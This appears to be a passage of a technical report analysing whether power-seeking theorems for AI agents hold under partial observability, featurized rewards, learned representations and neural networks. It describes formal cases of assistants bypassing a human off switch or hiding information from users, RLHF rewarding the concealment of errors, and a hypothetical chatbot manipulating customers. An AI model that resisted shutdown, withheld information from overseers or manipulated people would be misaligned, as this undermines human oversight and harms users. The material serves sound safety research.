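So an agent with a useless sensor has no overall tendency to survive in this example. Calculating POWER gives the same result. With the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in random order, the junction has a POWER of (5 + 20q)/3. That is about 8.3 with a perfect sensor, as in the original example, but only 5 with a useless one, the same as shutdown. The junction still has two doors leading to two rooms, but it gives the agent no more POWER than shutdown because the agent can't tell which door to use.

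The copy condition fails for every q below 1. A lottery here lists the probabilities of shutdown, room A and room B, in that order. Going left gives (1, 0, 0). Going right and using the sensor gives either (0, q, 1 − q) or (0, 1 − q, q), depending on which room the agent wants. Going right and ignoring the sensor gives (0, 1/2, 1/2), which is never better than both of the sensor lotteries, so an optimal agent never needs to choose it. As with the unreliable doors in the previous section, relabelling can't turn the certain outcome of going left into a gamble, so the theorem gives no guarantee even when the sensor is 99% accurate.

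A 70% sensor produces the same gambles as doors that fail 30% of the time, but more information can reduce the sensor's uncertainty. Suppose the agent can wait at the junction and take several independent readings. A majority vote over three readings raises its accuracy from 70% to about 78%, and a vote over eleven raises it to about 92%. With rewards of 10, 8 and 0, 92% accuracy is enough to restore the four-in-six majority. A switch that lit up the coin would remove the uncertainty entirely and restore the exact copies too.

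When checking a trained agent, we therefore have to count what it could find out as well as what it knows at the start. For example, a web-browsing agent that doesn't know how its server works may be able to look it up. We also have to count what the agent can remember. If the sensor gave its only reading at the start, an agent that responded only to its current observation couldn't use that reading at the junction, so its effective accuracy there would be one half.

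Improving the sensor is also an instrumental goal in this example, one that the fully observed theorems leave out. If the better room is worth x and the worse one y, raising the sensor's accuracy from q to q′ is worth (q′ − q)(x − y) to an agent at the junction. This is positive for every such agent that values the two rooms differently, and we don't need copies or orbits to show it.

### Options that survive ignorance

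The copies can still exist under partial observability. If we add a bench at the junction where the agent can stay forever, the bench becomes a fourth outcome, which the agent can reach with certainty even if it knows nothing about the coin. Swapping shutdown with the bench turns the left-hand lottery into one of the right-hand lotteries and leaves the lotteries between the rooms unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees that going right is at least as good as going left in at least half of every orbit.

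The true share is often higher. With rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0, an agent with a useless sensor goes right in 14 of the 24 orders, and an agent with a perfect sensor goes right in 18. This suggests a simple check for a real agent, which is to look for lasting outcomes it can reliably bring about despite what it can't see. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar building may not know where anything is, but it can usually stay where it is.

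Tarsney's argument about an off switch at the junction also holds when the agent has a bad sensor, because it does not rely on copies. It does require that the agent can find the switch and that the switch works.

### Rewards for what the agent observes

So far the rewards have depended on hidden outcomes. If they depend instead on what the agent observes, we don't need beliefs. Turner extended the counting argument to agents that don't see the full state by treating everything an agent observes from start to finish as one outcome. The result depends heavily on what the agent's utility function is allowed to take into account.

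Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment sees the world through a camera. If it goes left, the picture goes dark and stays dark. If it goes right, it faces a lamp with two buttons, one for red and one for green, and presses a button ten times. If utility depends only on the last picture, there are three outcomes (dark, red and green), so the two-to-one majority from the earlier three-outcome example applies.

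If utility can depend on the whole sequence of pictures, which Turner calls the observation history, going left still leads to only one history, the dark one, while going right can lead to any of 2^10, or 1,024. Swapping the dark history with each of these in turn gives 1,024 copies. So for at least 1,024 of every 1,025 utility functions in an orbit, going right is at least as good as going left.

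The tendency to survive disappears if utility also depends on the actions and the agent can keep pressing buttons in the dark, with no effect. Going left then leads to 1,024 different action-observation histories, the same number as going right. We can pair each left-hand history with a right-hand one and swap their utilities, which turns every utility function that favours left into one that favours right, and vice versa.

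| What utility depends on | Histories or pictures on the left | On the right | Share of the orbit that favours right if all utilities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last picture | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All pictures | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| All pictures and actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Seeing less can therefore strengthen the tendency. If every button press in the dark left a scratch on the wall, an agent that saw the scratches would have 1,024 different histories on the left as well. If the camera doesn't show the scratches, all those histories produce the same pictures, so a utility function over pictures gives them all the same value.

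The zero result for action-observation histories relies on counting futures in which a shut-down agent keeps issuing commands that do nothing. If shutdown ends the agent's activity, going left leads to only one history again, and the majority against going left returns. Adding a log of the agent's actions to its observations would not make it safe either, because many utility functions do not depend on the log, and among those the tendency is as strong as before. The zero result also relies on swaps that turn a utility function that does not depend on actions into one that does. If training rarely produces the second kind, we can learn little about the trained agent from these swaps.

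Randomness causes the same problem here as in the sensor example. Suppose a hidden coin decides which button turns the lamp red. The agent finds out with its first press, so it can control the last nine colours but not the first. Every policy that goes right now gives a gamble between a history that starts red and one that starts green. Going left still has a certain outcome, so no policy on the right gives a copy of it, and the theorem doesn't apply. The agent still goes left in fewer than 3 of every 1,025 members of an orbit, because on the right it can choose the best of 512 histories whichever colour comes first. One hidden bit hardly matters here, but it could remove the whole majority in the version with only two rooms.

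### Counting screens in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to observations in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects treasure. They ask whether an agent tends to leave the first room within 1,000 steps. The reward function may assign any number to each screen the game can show at step 1,000.

The reachable screens fall into two sets. O_leave contains the screens that can appear at step 1,000 only if the player has left the first room, and O_stay contains all the others. O_leave is much larger because it includes screens showing other rooms, more items and more possible scores. Let n be the size of O_leave divided by the size of O_stay, rounded down. By Proposition C.4, at least n times as many reward functions in every orbit lead a reward-maximising agent to a screen in O_leave as to one in O_stay.

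The proof pairs each screen in O_stay with a screen in O_leave and swaps their rewards. It repeats this with a new batch of screens from O_leave each time, until too few are left for another full batch. If there were 10 screens in O_stay and 95 in O_leave, this would give nine batches and a nine-to-one majority.

The last step is to relate the screen the agent ends on to whether it left the room. An agent can leave, come back and end on a screen it could also have reached by staying. Counting such a screen as "stay" therefore overstates how often the agent stays, so at least as large a majority holds for leaving the room (Corollary C.6).

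This result involves partial observation in one sense, because the reward depends on the screen, which doesn't show everything in the game's memory. But the proof assumes a chooser that can bring about any reachable screen, which Turner and Tadepalli note would take an exhaustive search through possible futures. Because the game is deterministic, the chooser always knows which screen each choice will lead to, so the proposition doesn't cover decisions under uncertainty.

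Turner and Tadepalli write that in a random environment the agent would choose between distributions over screens and "the analysis would proceed similarly". That is true only if those distributions contain the necessary copies, and the sensor example shows how easily they can lack them. Turner and Tadepalli also analyze rewards for the items a player carries and algorithms that have to explore the game, which raise separate questions about features and learning.

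### What later theorems say about POMDPs

No later theorem has clearly filled this gap. *The Veto Variable*, a review from September 2026, lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and reinforcement learning in small grid environments. The list does not include partially observable environments. Thorstad also lists several theorems that followed the 2021 paper, none of them for POMDPs.

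The nearest recent result is a proposition by Nayebi about corrigibility, meaning an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It uses five criteria: the agent should shut down when asked, not prevent its shutdown, not cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise do its job. Nayebi considers finite POMDPs with a shutdown action that makes all later rewards zero, an action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant, and catastrophic states that earn positive reward by mistake. According to the proposition, no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent meet all five criteria in every POMDP of this kind.

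If shutting down is worth zero, the agent prefers to continue whenever its belief gives continuing a positive expected value. This holds for any belief, so it applies under partial observability too. But it requires the shutdown reward to be fixed at zero. In the three-outcome example, an agent with rooms worth 10 and 5 would then always go right, and one with rooms worth −10 and −5 would always go left. Shutdown never swaps its reward with a room, so there is no orbit to count. The proposition shows that a single reward function can't guarantee corrigible behaviour everywhere, not that most reward functions favour survival.

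### Off switches when people and AI know different things

Other researchers have studied shutdown under partial observability by asking when an AI assistant should let a person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the plan or switch it off. Only the human knows whether they will like the plan. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average, because a rational human approves the plan if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad.

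Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

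| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user says no, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the user says yes. The expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits when the code is modern, the user still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies.

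So an assistant that shares a rational user's payoff can still have reason to bypass the off switch. In this example, it does so because it has useful private information and no other way to share it. When the assistant waits, the user can infer that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits if the user's observations contain everything relevant in the assistant's, even if neither side knows the full state. The same holds if the assistant can send the user its whole observation. If instead the assistant knows everything the user knows, it never needs to wait.

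Between these extremes, giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant wait more often. A variant of the file example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant always waits and the expected payoff is 1. When the user sees the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. With the extra digit, the pair can avoid the worst combination, which loses 5, and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant waits less often.

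Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less, and so can giving it one more message to send. Extra information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but the best policy can involve less deference. So although a worse sensor made survival optimal for fewer reward functions in the sensor example, limiting what an AI sees won't necessarily make it easier to switch off.

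These theorems describe what can happen under one shared payoff function, so they don't show that bypassing the switch is common across goals. They also assume a single round, no penalty for asking the human, and optimal play. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are natural. Acting without asking is worrying only when the payoff function leaves out something the user wants, as payoff functions tend to do.

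Nayebi shows that a designer can remove the incentive in a version of this game by changing the reward. The assistant gets a bonus for waiting and a penalty for acting alone or switching itself off, both large enough that no gain on the task can outweigh them. Every optimal policy then waits whenever it can, whatever the two sides observe. Like the bonus for going left in the previous section, this bonus is attached to an action, so it stays in place when the orbit theorems swap rewards between outcomes. Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned these rewards imperfectly. But the bound uses the largest error over all possible histories, which is hard to measure for a neural network that will encounter histories nobody has tested.

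### Interfering with what people see

An agent can also influence what people know. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share a human's reward function but don't know all of it. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human more information.

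Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies for the user and a well-meaning assistant requires the assistant to hide information from the user, even though a single decision-maker never loses by having more information. In their example, a user asks for a list of ten versions of a software package. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't tell the user. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that the user picks one that works.

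The short list contains less information than the full one if we look at the action alone. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer that every version on the short list is compatible, and so learns more from it. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when we take the assistant's whole policy into account. The assistant never needs to interfere, even at the level of single actions, if it has no private information or has an effortless and unlimited channel to the user. Real channels don't meet that standard, since reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them.

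Human error can also give an assistant an incentive to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two command options, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual says which option is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. The user is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, and so makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. The expected payoff is about 3.86 with the manual. With only the summary, the user values the better option at its average of 4 and makes fewer mistakes, which raises the expected payoff to about 3.93, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

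An assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. In another example, it makes two similar computers look very different, so that the user's choice between them reveals a preference the assistant can use later. This works only if the user chooses naively, and the assistant doesn't need to do it if the two can communicate freely with each other.

These assistants control what people see while serving the user's own reward function. An agent with bad goals could do the same to gain power over people. So if a trained agent hides information from its overseers, that alone doesn't show that it has one of the many goals for which survival is optimal.

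The training method can matter as much as the goal. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software on a machine with logging turned off. Installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if it succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user's best choice is to skip the experiment and get 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a success and gets 1/2 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on and reveals its own failures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behaviour, can instead reward hiding error messages, because raters who can't see a failure may give a better rating. The information is hidden from the human, so an agent that saw the full state could still learn to deceive. A Berkeley thesis, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, covers this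 kind of deception alongside the off-switch and interference results.

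## Checking agents that group states or learn their own representation

The 2021 theorems allow a reward function to give any number to any state, but nobody writes a separate reward for each of a trillion states. Developers reward what they can measure, such as dots eaten or goals scored, and an agent trained on such a reward has little need to distinguish states that differ only in other ways. So both the reward function and the agent may treat many states as one. This grouping leaves fewer things to permute, which can strengthen or weaken the agent's tendency to survive.

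### Rewards that depend on features

A featurization maps each state to a short list of numbers, its features. In the simplest case, the developer picks one weight for each feature, and the reward of state s is R(s) = α · feat(s), where α is the list of weights. An orbit then contains every reordering of the weights, rather than every way of distributing rewards among states. Turner extended the counting argument to these rewards, although he later rejected the idea that a reward function is a trained agent's goal.

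One of his examples is a small grid. If the agent goes left, it can settle on a triangle or a blank square. If it goes right, it can settle on a circle, a star or a blank square. Suppose first that each of these five squares can have its own reward. The right side then contains one copy of the left side and one extra square, which isn't enough for a second copy, so the theorem guarantees only that going right is at least as good in half of every orbit.

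Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with one weight each for triangle, circle and star, and a blank square always worth 0. The feature lists available on the left are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and those on the right are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Swapping triangle with circle turns the left-hand set into part of the right-hand set, and so does swapping triangle with star. These two copies raise the guarantee from one half to two thirds. With weights 10, 5 and 0, this is the earlier three-outcome example with the triangle in place of shutdown.

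Restricting the rewards strengthens the guarantee because the blank squares no longer have rewards of their own. No reward function can therefore make the left-hand blank square the single best place to be.

### When a symmetry carries over to features

Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry between states to produce one between features. Let φ be a permutation of the states that turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. It carries over if some permutation P of the features satisfies

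feat(φ(s)) = P · feat(s) for every state s.

Swapping the states and then computing the features must give the same result as computing the features and then swapping the features. In the grid, let φ swap the triangle with the circle and the two blank squares with each other. Swapping the states takes the triangle to the circle, whose features are (0, 1, 0). Computing the triangle's features first gives (1, 0, 0), and swapping the first two entries then gives (0, 1, 0) again. The blank squares' features are all zeros, so both orders give the same result for them too.

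Some pairings of states fail this test. If φ paired the triangle with the right-hand blank square, for example, reordering the features would have to turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0), which is impossible. The grid still passes because the test requires only one suitable pairing.

Another of Turner's grids looks as symmetrical but has no suitable pairing. The features are the agent's coordinates, and the reward is α₁x + α₂y. Going left, the agent can settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1). Going right, it can settle at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The only way to relabel two features is to swap them, which turns the left-hand set into (0, −1) and (−1, −1). Neither point is available on the right, so the right-hand set contains no copy of the left-hand set and there is no guarantee. For example, if both weights are −1, the agent goes left, and it still goes left after the weights are swapped.

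Going right is better exactly when 2α₁ + α₂ is positive. So the agent goes right if both weights are positive and left if both are negative, even if we swap them. Reversing both signs always reverses the choice. Whether agents tend to go right therefore depends on whether developers would use negative weights, which we can't learn by permuting the weights.

The signs of the reward weights matter in larger environments too. Turner considers agents trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed opponent, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the player's final resources. If any weight is positive, the agent has to survive and gather that resource, but if all of them are negative, it can throw everything away and has no reason to avoid losing. In a game where the player starts with a huge stock, though, even an agent with only negative weights might seek power first, by building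 more factories to use up the stock or crippling the opponent to avoid interruptions.

Units are easier to overlook. Suppose the triangle feature is 3 instead of 1 when the agent stands on the triangle. A developer can still choose weights that give the three shapes any rewards, so the set of possible reward functions is unchanged. But going left now yields (3, 0, 0), and no reordering turns that into (0, 1, 0). With the weights 10, 5 and 0, the triangle is worth 30, 15 or 0, and the agent goes left in four of the six orders instead of two. So anyone who applies the theorem to a reward that adds up iron ore and coal, say, has to explain why swapping those two weights is a fair comparison.

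### Few features, few copies

Features can also eliminate a large majority. Suppose survival leads to a thousand outcomes and death to one. If each outcome can have its own reward, the majority for survival is a thousand to one. Turner points out that if the only features are "dead" and "alive", there are just two weights, and death has the higher reward in one of their two possible orders. The same features turn the two-to-one majority in the three-outcome example into a tie, because both rooms then have the same reward.

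Turner and Tadepalli work out a case between these extremes for Montezuma's Revenge. The reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying at the end and the weight given to each item, whereas in the previous section's version every final screen could have its own reward. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet or nothing, among other possibilities. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives three copies of the options for staying, all available to a player who leaves, so at least three times as many orders of the weights favour leaving as favour staying.

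| What the reward depends on | Options on one side | Options on the other side | Guaranteed majority for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five squares | 2 squares | 3 squares | 1 to 1 |
| Shape | triangle, blank | circle, star, blank | 2 to 1 |
| Coordinates | (−1, 0), (−1, −1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | none |
| Dead or alive | dead | alive | 1 to 1 |
| Items in Montezuma's Revenge | key, nothing | sword, torch, amulet, nothing and others | 3 to 1 |

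The formal statement, Proposition C.9, covers all weights, but the last steps of its proof rely on the weights being positive. For positive weights, the guarantee could be stronger. Turner and Tadepalli mention that a player who explores more rooms can hold a sword and the key together. If both weights are positive, holding both is always better than holding the key alone, so an optimal player would leave under all 24 orders of four different weights, not just the guaranteed 18.

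A reward whose weights are all zero causes a different problem. Permuting the weights doesn't change the reward, so it can't retarget the agent. An agent trained without a reward signal tends to stay in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude this reward when they discuss trained agents.

Featurized rewards partly answer the complaint that the original theorems count reward functions nobody would write. A developer could easily reorder four item weights, though the result may be a reward no developer would want. If a cleaning robot gets 5 points for each piece of dirt it collects and loses 20 for each vase it breaks, swapping the weights would reward it for breaking vases. As before, the permuted rewards have to belong to the set under consideration, and features only make that set easier to describe.

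### Groupings that respect the reward

So far the simplification has been in the reward. An agent can also simplify its own picture of the environment by treating several states as one, which is called state abstraction. A grouping loses nothing that matters if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions for every action:

- s and t give the same reward;
- s and t give the same probability of moving to each group.

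A grouping that meets these conditions is a bisimulation. From s and t, the agent gets the same immediate reward and has the same probability of reaching each group next, and this also holds for any two states that share a group at later steps. A policy that is optimal for the groups is therefore optimal for the original states.

The orbit theorems permute rewards among states, but a bisimulation can merge two states only if their rewards are equal. So a grouping that merges two different states, s and t, can't be a bisimulation for every reward function in a full orbit unless the rewards are all the same. If any two states have different rewards, some permutation assigns those rewards to s and t, which a bisimulation then can't merge.

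In the three-outcome example, if the rewards for shutdown, room A and room B are (10, 5, 5), an agent can merge the two rooms without loss because their rewards are equal. In the other two members of that orbit, (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10), the rooms have different rewards, and merging them loses that difference. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, the rooms' rewards differ in all six orders, so merging is never lossless.

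A designer who keeps such a grouping has two options. The first is to allow only reward functions that give merged states equal rewards. One then counts groups instead of states, as with the dead-or-alive features. Merging the rooms leaves one group on each side, so neither has a majority, while merging states on the shutdown side increases the rooms' share. In Thorstad's Dreamland, three sleeping states on the left gave shutdown a majority of three fifths. Merging them into one restores the rooms' two-to-one majority but excludes every reward function that prefers one kind of sleep to another.

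The other option is to allow all reward functions and accept that the agent can't follow some of them. Suppose it has merged the rooms, entered both equally often, and learned the average of their rewards. With rewards of 10, 8 and 0, it goes right only in the two orders where shutdown is worth 0. If shutdown is worth 8, the agent values each room at 5, although one of them is worth 10. The results match those for the agent with the useless sensor in the previous section, because discarding information in the representation has the same effect as never receiving it.

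### Representations that change with the reward

*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) described extracting the right state representation from raw observations as an art that human designers performed. A neural network learns much of its representation during training, and what it learns depends on the reward. This complicates the counting argument, because permuting the reward can also change the representation.

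That can help the argument. Suppose developers train an agent on (10, 8, 0). The best policy is to shut down, so the agent never needs to tell the rooms apart and may merge them. If the developers swap the rewards of shutdown and room A and train a new agent from scratch, it has a reason to separate the rooms and may learn to enter room A. If it does, the training process as a whole has followed the permutation, which no single representation that merges the rooms could do.

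Now suppose the developers keep the first agent's representation and retrain only the part that chooses actions. The rooms are still merged, so they still appear to be worth 5. Shutdown is now worth 8, so the agent still chooses to shut down. The result therefore depends on whether the permuted reward applies to the whole training process or only to a final stage. For an agent built on a pretrained network, it depends on whether pretraining preserved the distinctions that the permuted rewards depend on. A network trained on a very wide range of data will often have preserved them, but this needs to be tested for the specific distinctions at issue.

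A similar problem arises for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of the environment such a model has to get right. One step of planning takes a policy π and a function v that gives a value to every state, and computes

T_π v(s) = the expected value of (reward + γ · v(next state)).

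T_π is the Bellman operator for policy π. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if applying T_π gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model.

In the running example, suppose shutdown is worth 10, room A is worth 5 and room B is worth 0. If a door leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B 30% of the time, the door is worth 3.5. It is also worth 3.5 in a wrong model where it leads to shutdown 35% of the time and to room B 65% of the time. An agent with these values therefore loses nothing by believing that the door may lead to shutdown.

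If we swap the values of shutdown and room A, the real door is worth 7, but in the wrong model it is worth only 1.75. Since shutting down is worth 5, an agent that kept the wrong model would shut down when it should use the door. Only the true probabilities give the right value for the door under both orders.

Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and that with enough of both, only the true model is left. For example, an environment with five states and two actions has 40 free transition probabilities. Value equivalence for two independent policies and three independent functions leaves at most 20 of them free, and with five independent functions it leaves none.

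*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by the same group, weakens the requirement on the model, which now only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many models can do this even for all policies at once, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. The model may be completely wrong about any part of the state that never affects these values, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a program that learns its own model for planning, can be understood as reducing an upper bound on the error in these values.

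Which features are background depends on the reward, so permuting the reward can make a background feature the most important one. An agent that performs very well on its own reward may have a model that works only for that reward, so its performance is little evidence of how it would do on the other rewards in the orbit.

### How much an agent has to know about its environment

An agent with a single goal can do well with very little knowledge of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from an optimal policy. The calculation assumes that all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand and that the policy is deterministic, has no memory and sees the full state. If the reward function isn't constant, the observer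 learns exactly n log₂ m bits from the optimal policy, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions.

Their proof also uses swaps, but of parts of the environment instead of rewards. With n states and m actions, there are m^n deterministic policies. Exchanging the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so knowing which policy is best gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With five states and two actions, that is 5 bits about an environment with 40 free probabilities. The network behind the policy may encode more, since the result measures only what can be inferred from the policy.

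An agent that can pursue many goals reveals much more. A simple version of the method comes from Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Suppose we want to know how often a door leads to room A, and the true answer is 30%. We offer an optimal agent a choice between two goals, and its first move commits it to one of them:

- use the door once and end up in room A;
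- use the door three times and never end up in room A.

The chance of success is 0.3 for the first goal and 0.7³, or about 0.34, for the second, so the agent picks the second. If the second goal requires four misses instead of three, its chance falls to 0.24 and the agent picks the first. From these two choices, we can work out that the door leads to room A between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. More questions narrow the range further.

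Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, had proved a theorem of this kind for agents that are not optimal. The agent is given a goal, which is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite, fully observed environment whose rules don't change over time and in which every state can be reached from every other.

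Under these assumptions the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must have learned an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P itself, so the agent's model might give the event zero probability.

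The theorem needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state even if its policy cannot be used to bound the transition probabilities. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

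### Models of hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds in partially observable environments. Cifuentes extends it to those environments and to agents that choose at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between two incompatible goals always has at least half the best chance of success, and its coin flips reveal nothing about the environment. With P at 0.5 and 100 uses of the door, the error is at most about 0.08 if the failure rate is 10% and at most about 0.18 if it is 49%.

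Cifuentes explains how an agent that can't tell any two states apart could still have to know how they are connected. The goals in the proof don't require the agent to find its way. Its first move commits it to one of two goals, and after that it can act at random and will eventually pass through the relevant state often enough. It only needs to know which goal is likelier to succeed. So the theorem doesn't show that the agent keeps track of where it is, as an agent with a good belief state would.

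Two features of the set-up make this possible. First, the goals are about hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If goals were about observations and all states looked alike, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions. Second, there is no penalty for slowness. Cifuentes notes that such a penalty might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good policy. Real agents usually have limited time and goals whose achievement they can observe, so this extension applies to them less well than its title suggests.

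### What a world model adds to the argument

These theorems imply that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, its policy must encode what its actions lead to, however it learned the tasks. This removes one reason for doubting that power-seeking results apply to trained agents, which is that an agent trained without an explicit model of the world can't know which actions keep it running.

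Both theorems assume that every state can be reached from every other, so they don't apply to permanent shutdown. The method relies on offering the agent the same gamble many times, and an agent can shut down permanently only once. A pause from which someone later restarts the agent would satisfy this assumption, but the three-outcome example doesn't.

An agent of this kind is also retargetable, but through its instructions, since it pursues whichever goal it receives. If it succeeds at every goal, it also succeeds when someone tells it to go to a state where it is idle. Counting over its possible instructions shows what it would do if people gave it instructions at random, which is different from a tendency of its own. A world model also doesn't supply the copies that the power-seeking theorems need. If the environment lacks those copies, an accurate model of it lacks them too, so the theorems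 don't apply in that model.

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look inside the network. They typically train a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read a feature such as the position of a game piece from the network's internal activity. Then they change that activity and check whether the agent behaves as if the piece had moved. Richens and colleagues cite several such results, including 2025 work by Bush and colleagues, as signs that agents trained without a model may learn one and even plan with it.

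Such experiments bear more directly on power-seeking than the theorems do, because changing information inside the network and seeing the agent's behaviour change shows that the agent uses that information. But Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the probe. Each probe also fits one agent in one environment, and may stop working after further training. Finding that an agent plans its moves in a puzzle also doesn't show that it represents its own off switch or takes it into account when planning.

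### Who decides what counts as a state

Critics of the theorems noticed early on that the conclusions seem to depend on how someone defines the states. For example, an agent might record each of its actions in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the state diagram becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere. When each state's reward is an independent random draw, every state in this tree has the same POWER, and instrumental convergence disappears.

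Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the states can't be chosen arbitrarily once there is an actual agent. Its developers have decided what input it receives and which actions it can output, and these decisions, together with the environment, determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, for example, neither the agent's input nor the rewards that developers can specify distinguish "5 googolplex" different "game over" states. If they did, most reward functions would favour dying.

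One objection was that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Turner replied that the design of a given agent is a matter of fact, which seems right. But it means that two agents doing the same job in the same building can get different verdicts because one receives a longer history as input. The reply also doesn't cover an agent's learned representation, which may merge inputs that the developers' encoding keeps separate.

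One example still in dispute is a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far and which can keep writing even after the customer has closed the browser window. Each message leads to a new state with the same number of possible continuations, so POWER is constant. Turner accepted this and concluded that optimal policies in this model have no particular tendencies. A critic found that hard to believe, because a capable enough chatbot rewarded for payments might manipulate the customer, arrange for someone to hack a bank, and try to stop anyone who interfered. Turner objected that the argument was about one reward function, while instrumental convergence is about most of them, and that a model without banks or computers can't show what an agent would do with them.

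The disagreement shrinks once we consider how to weight reward functions. As with the lamp in the previous section, a log of the agent's actions removes the tendency only if we give equal weight to all the reward functions that depend on the log. The critic thought we should give more weight to simple reward functions, and Turner also expected real goals to be structured enough for the tendency to return. In support, the critic added that a security camera in a robot's room is a log too, and few people would expect installing one to remove the robot's tendency to stay on.

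This matters for language models because a chat model's input normally includes everything it has written in the conversation, so its state contains a log of its own actions. Whether the theorems apply then depends on which rewards for transcripts we count and on whether shutdown ends the transcript. If the reward depends only on a few features, such as whether the customer paid, the transcript's length no longer matters, and we have to look for copies among those features.

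## Checking agents that use neural networks instead of tables

A neural network shares parameters across its estimates, so training that raises its estimate for room A usually changes its estimates for room B and shutdown too. How much they change depends on the network's architecture and starting weights.

A neural network may have no parameter setting that gives the best policy for some reward function. Swapping the rewards of two outcomes may also fail to swap the agent's choices, because the network treats the outcomes differently whatever their rewards are. The retargetability theorem applies only if the choices swap with the rewards.

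### A straight line through three rewards

A straight line is about the simplest model with shared parameters. The example below is original to this report. Each outcome has a position x, and the agent estimates its reward as a + bx. Training uses least squares, choosing the a and b that minimise the sum of squared errors over the three outcomes. The agent then picks the outcome with the highest estimate. It sees the full state, can reach every outcome and has seen all three rewards, so its only limitation is that it has two parameters instead of three.

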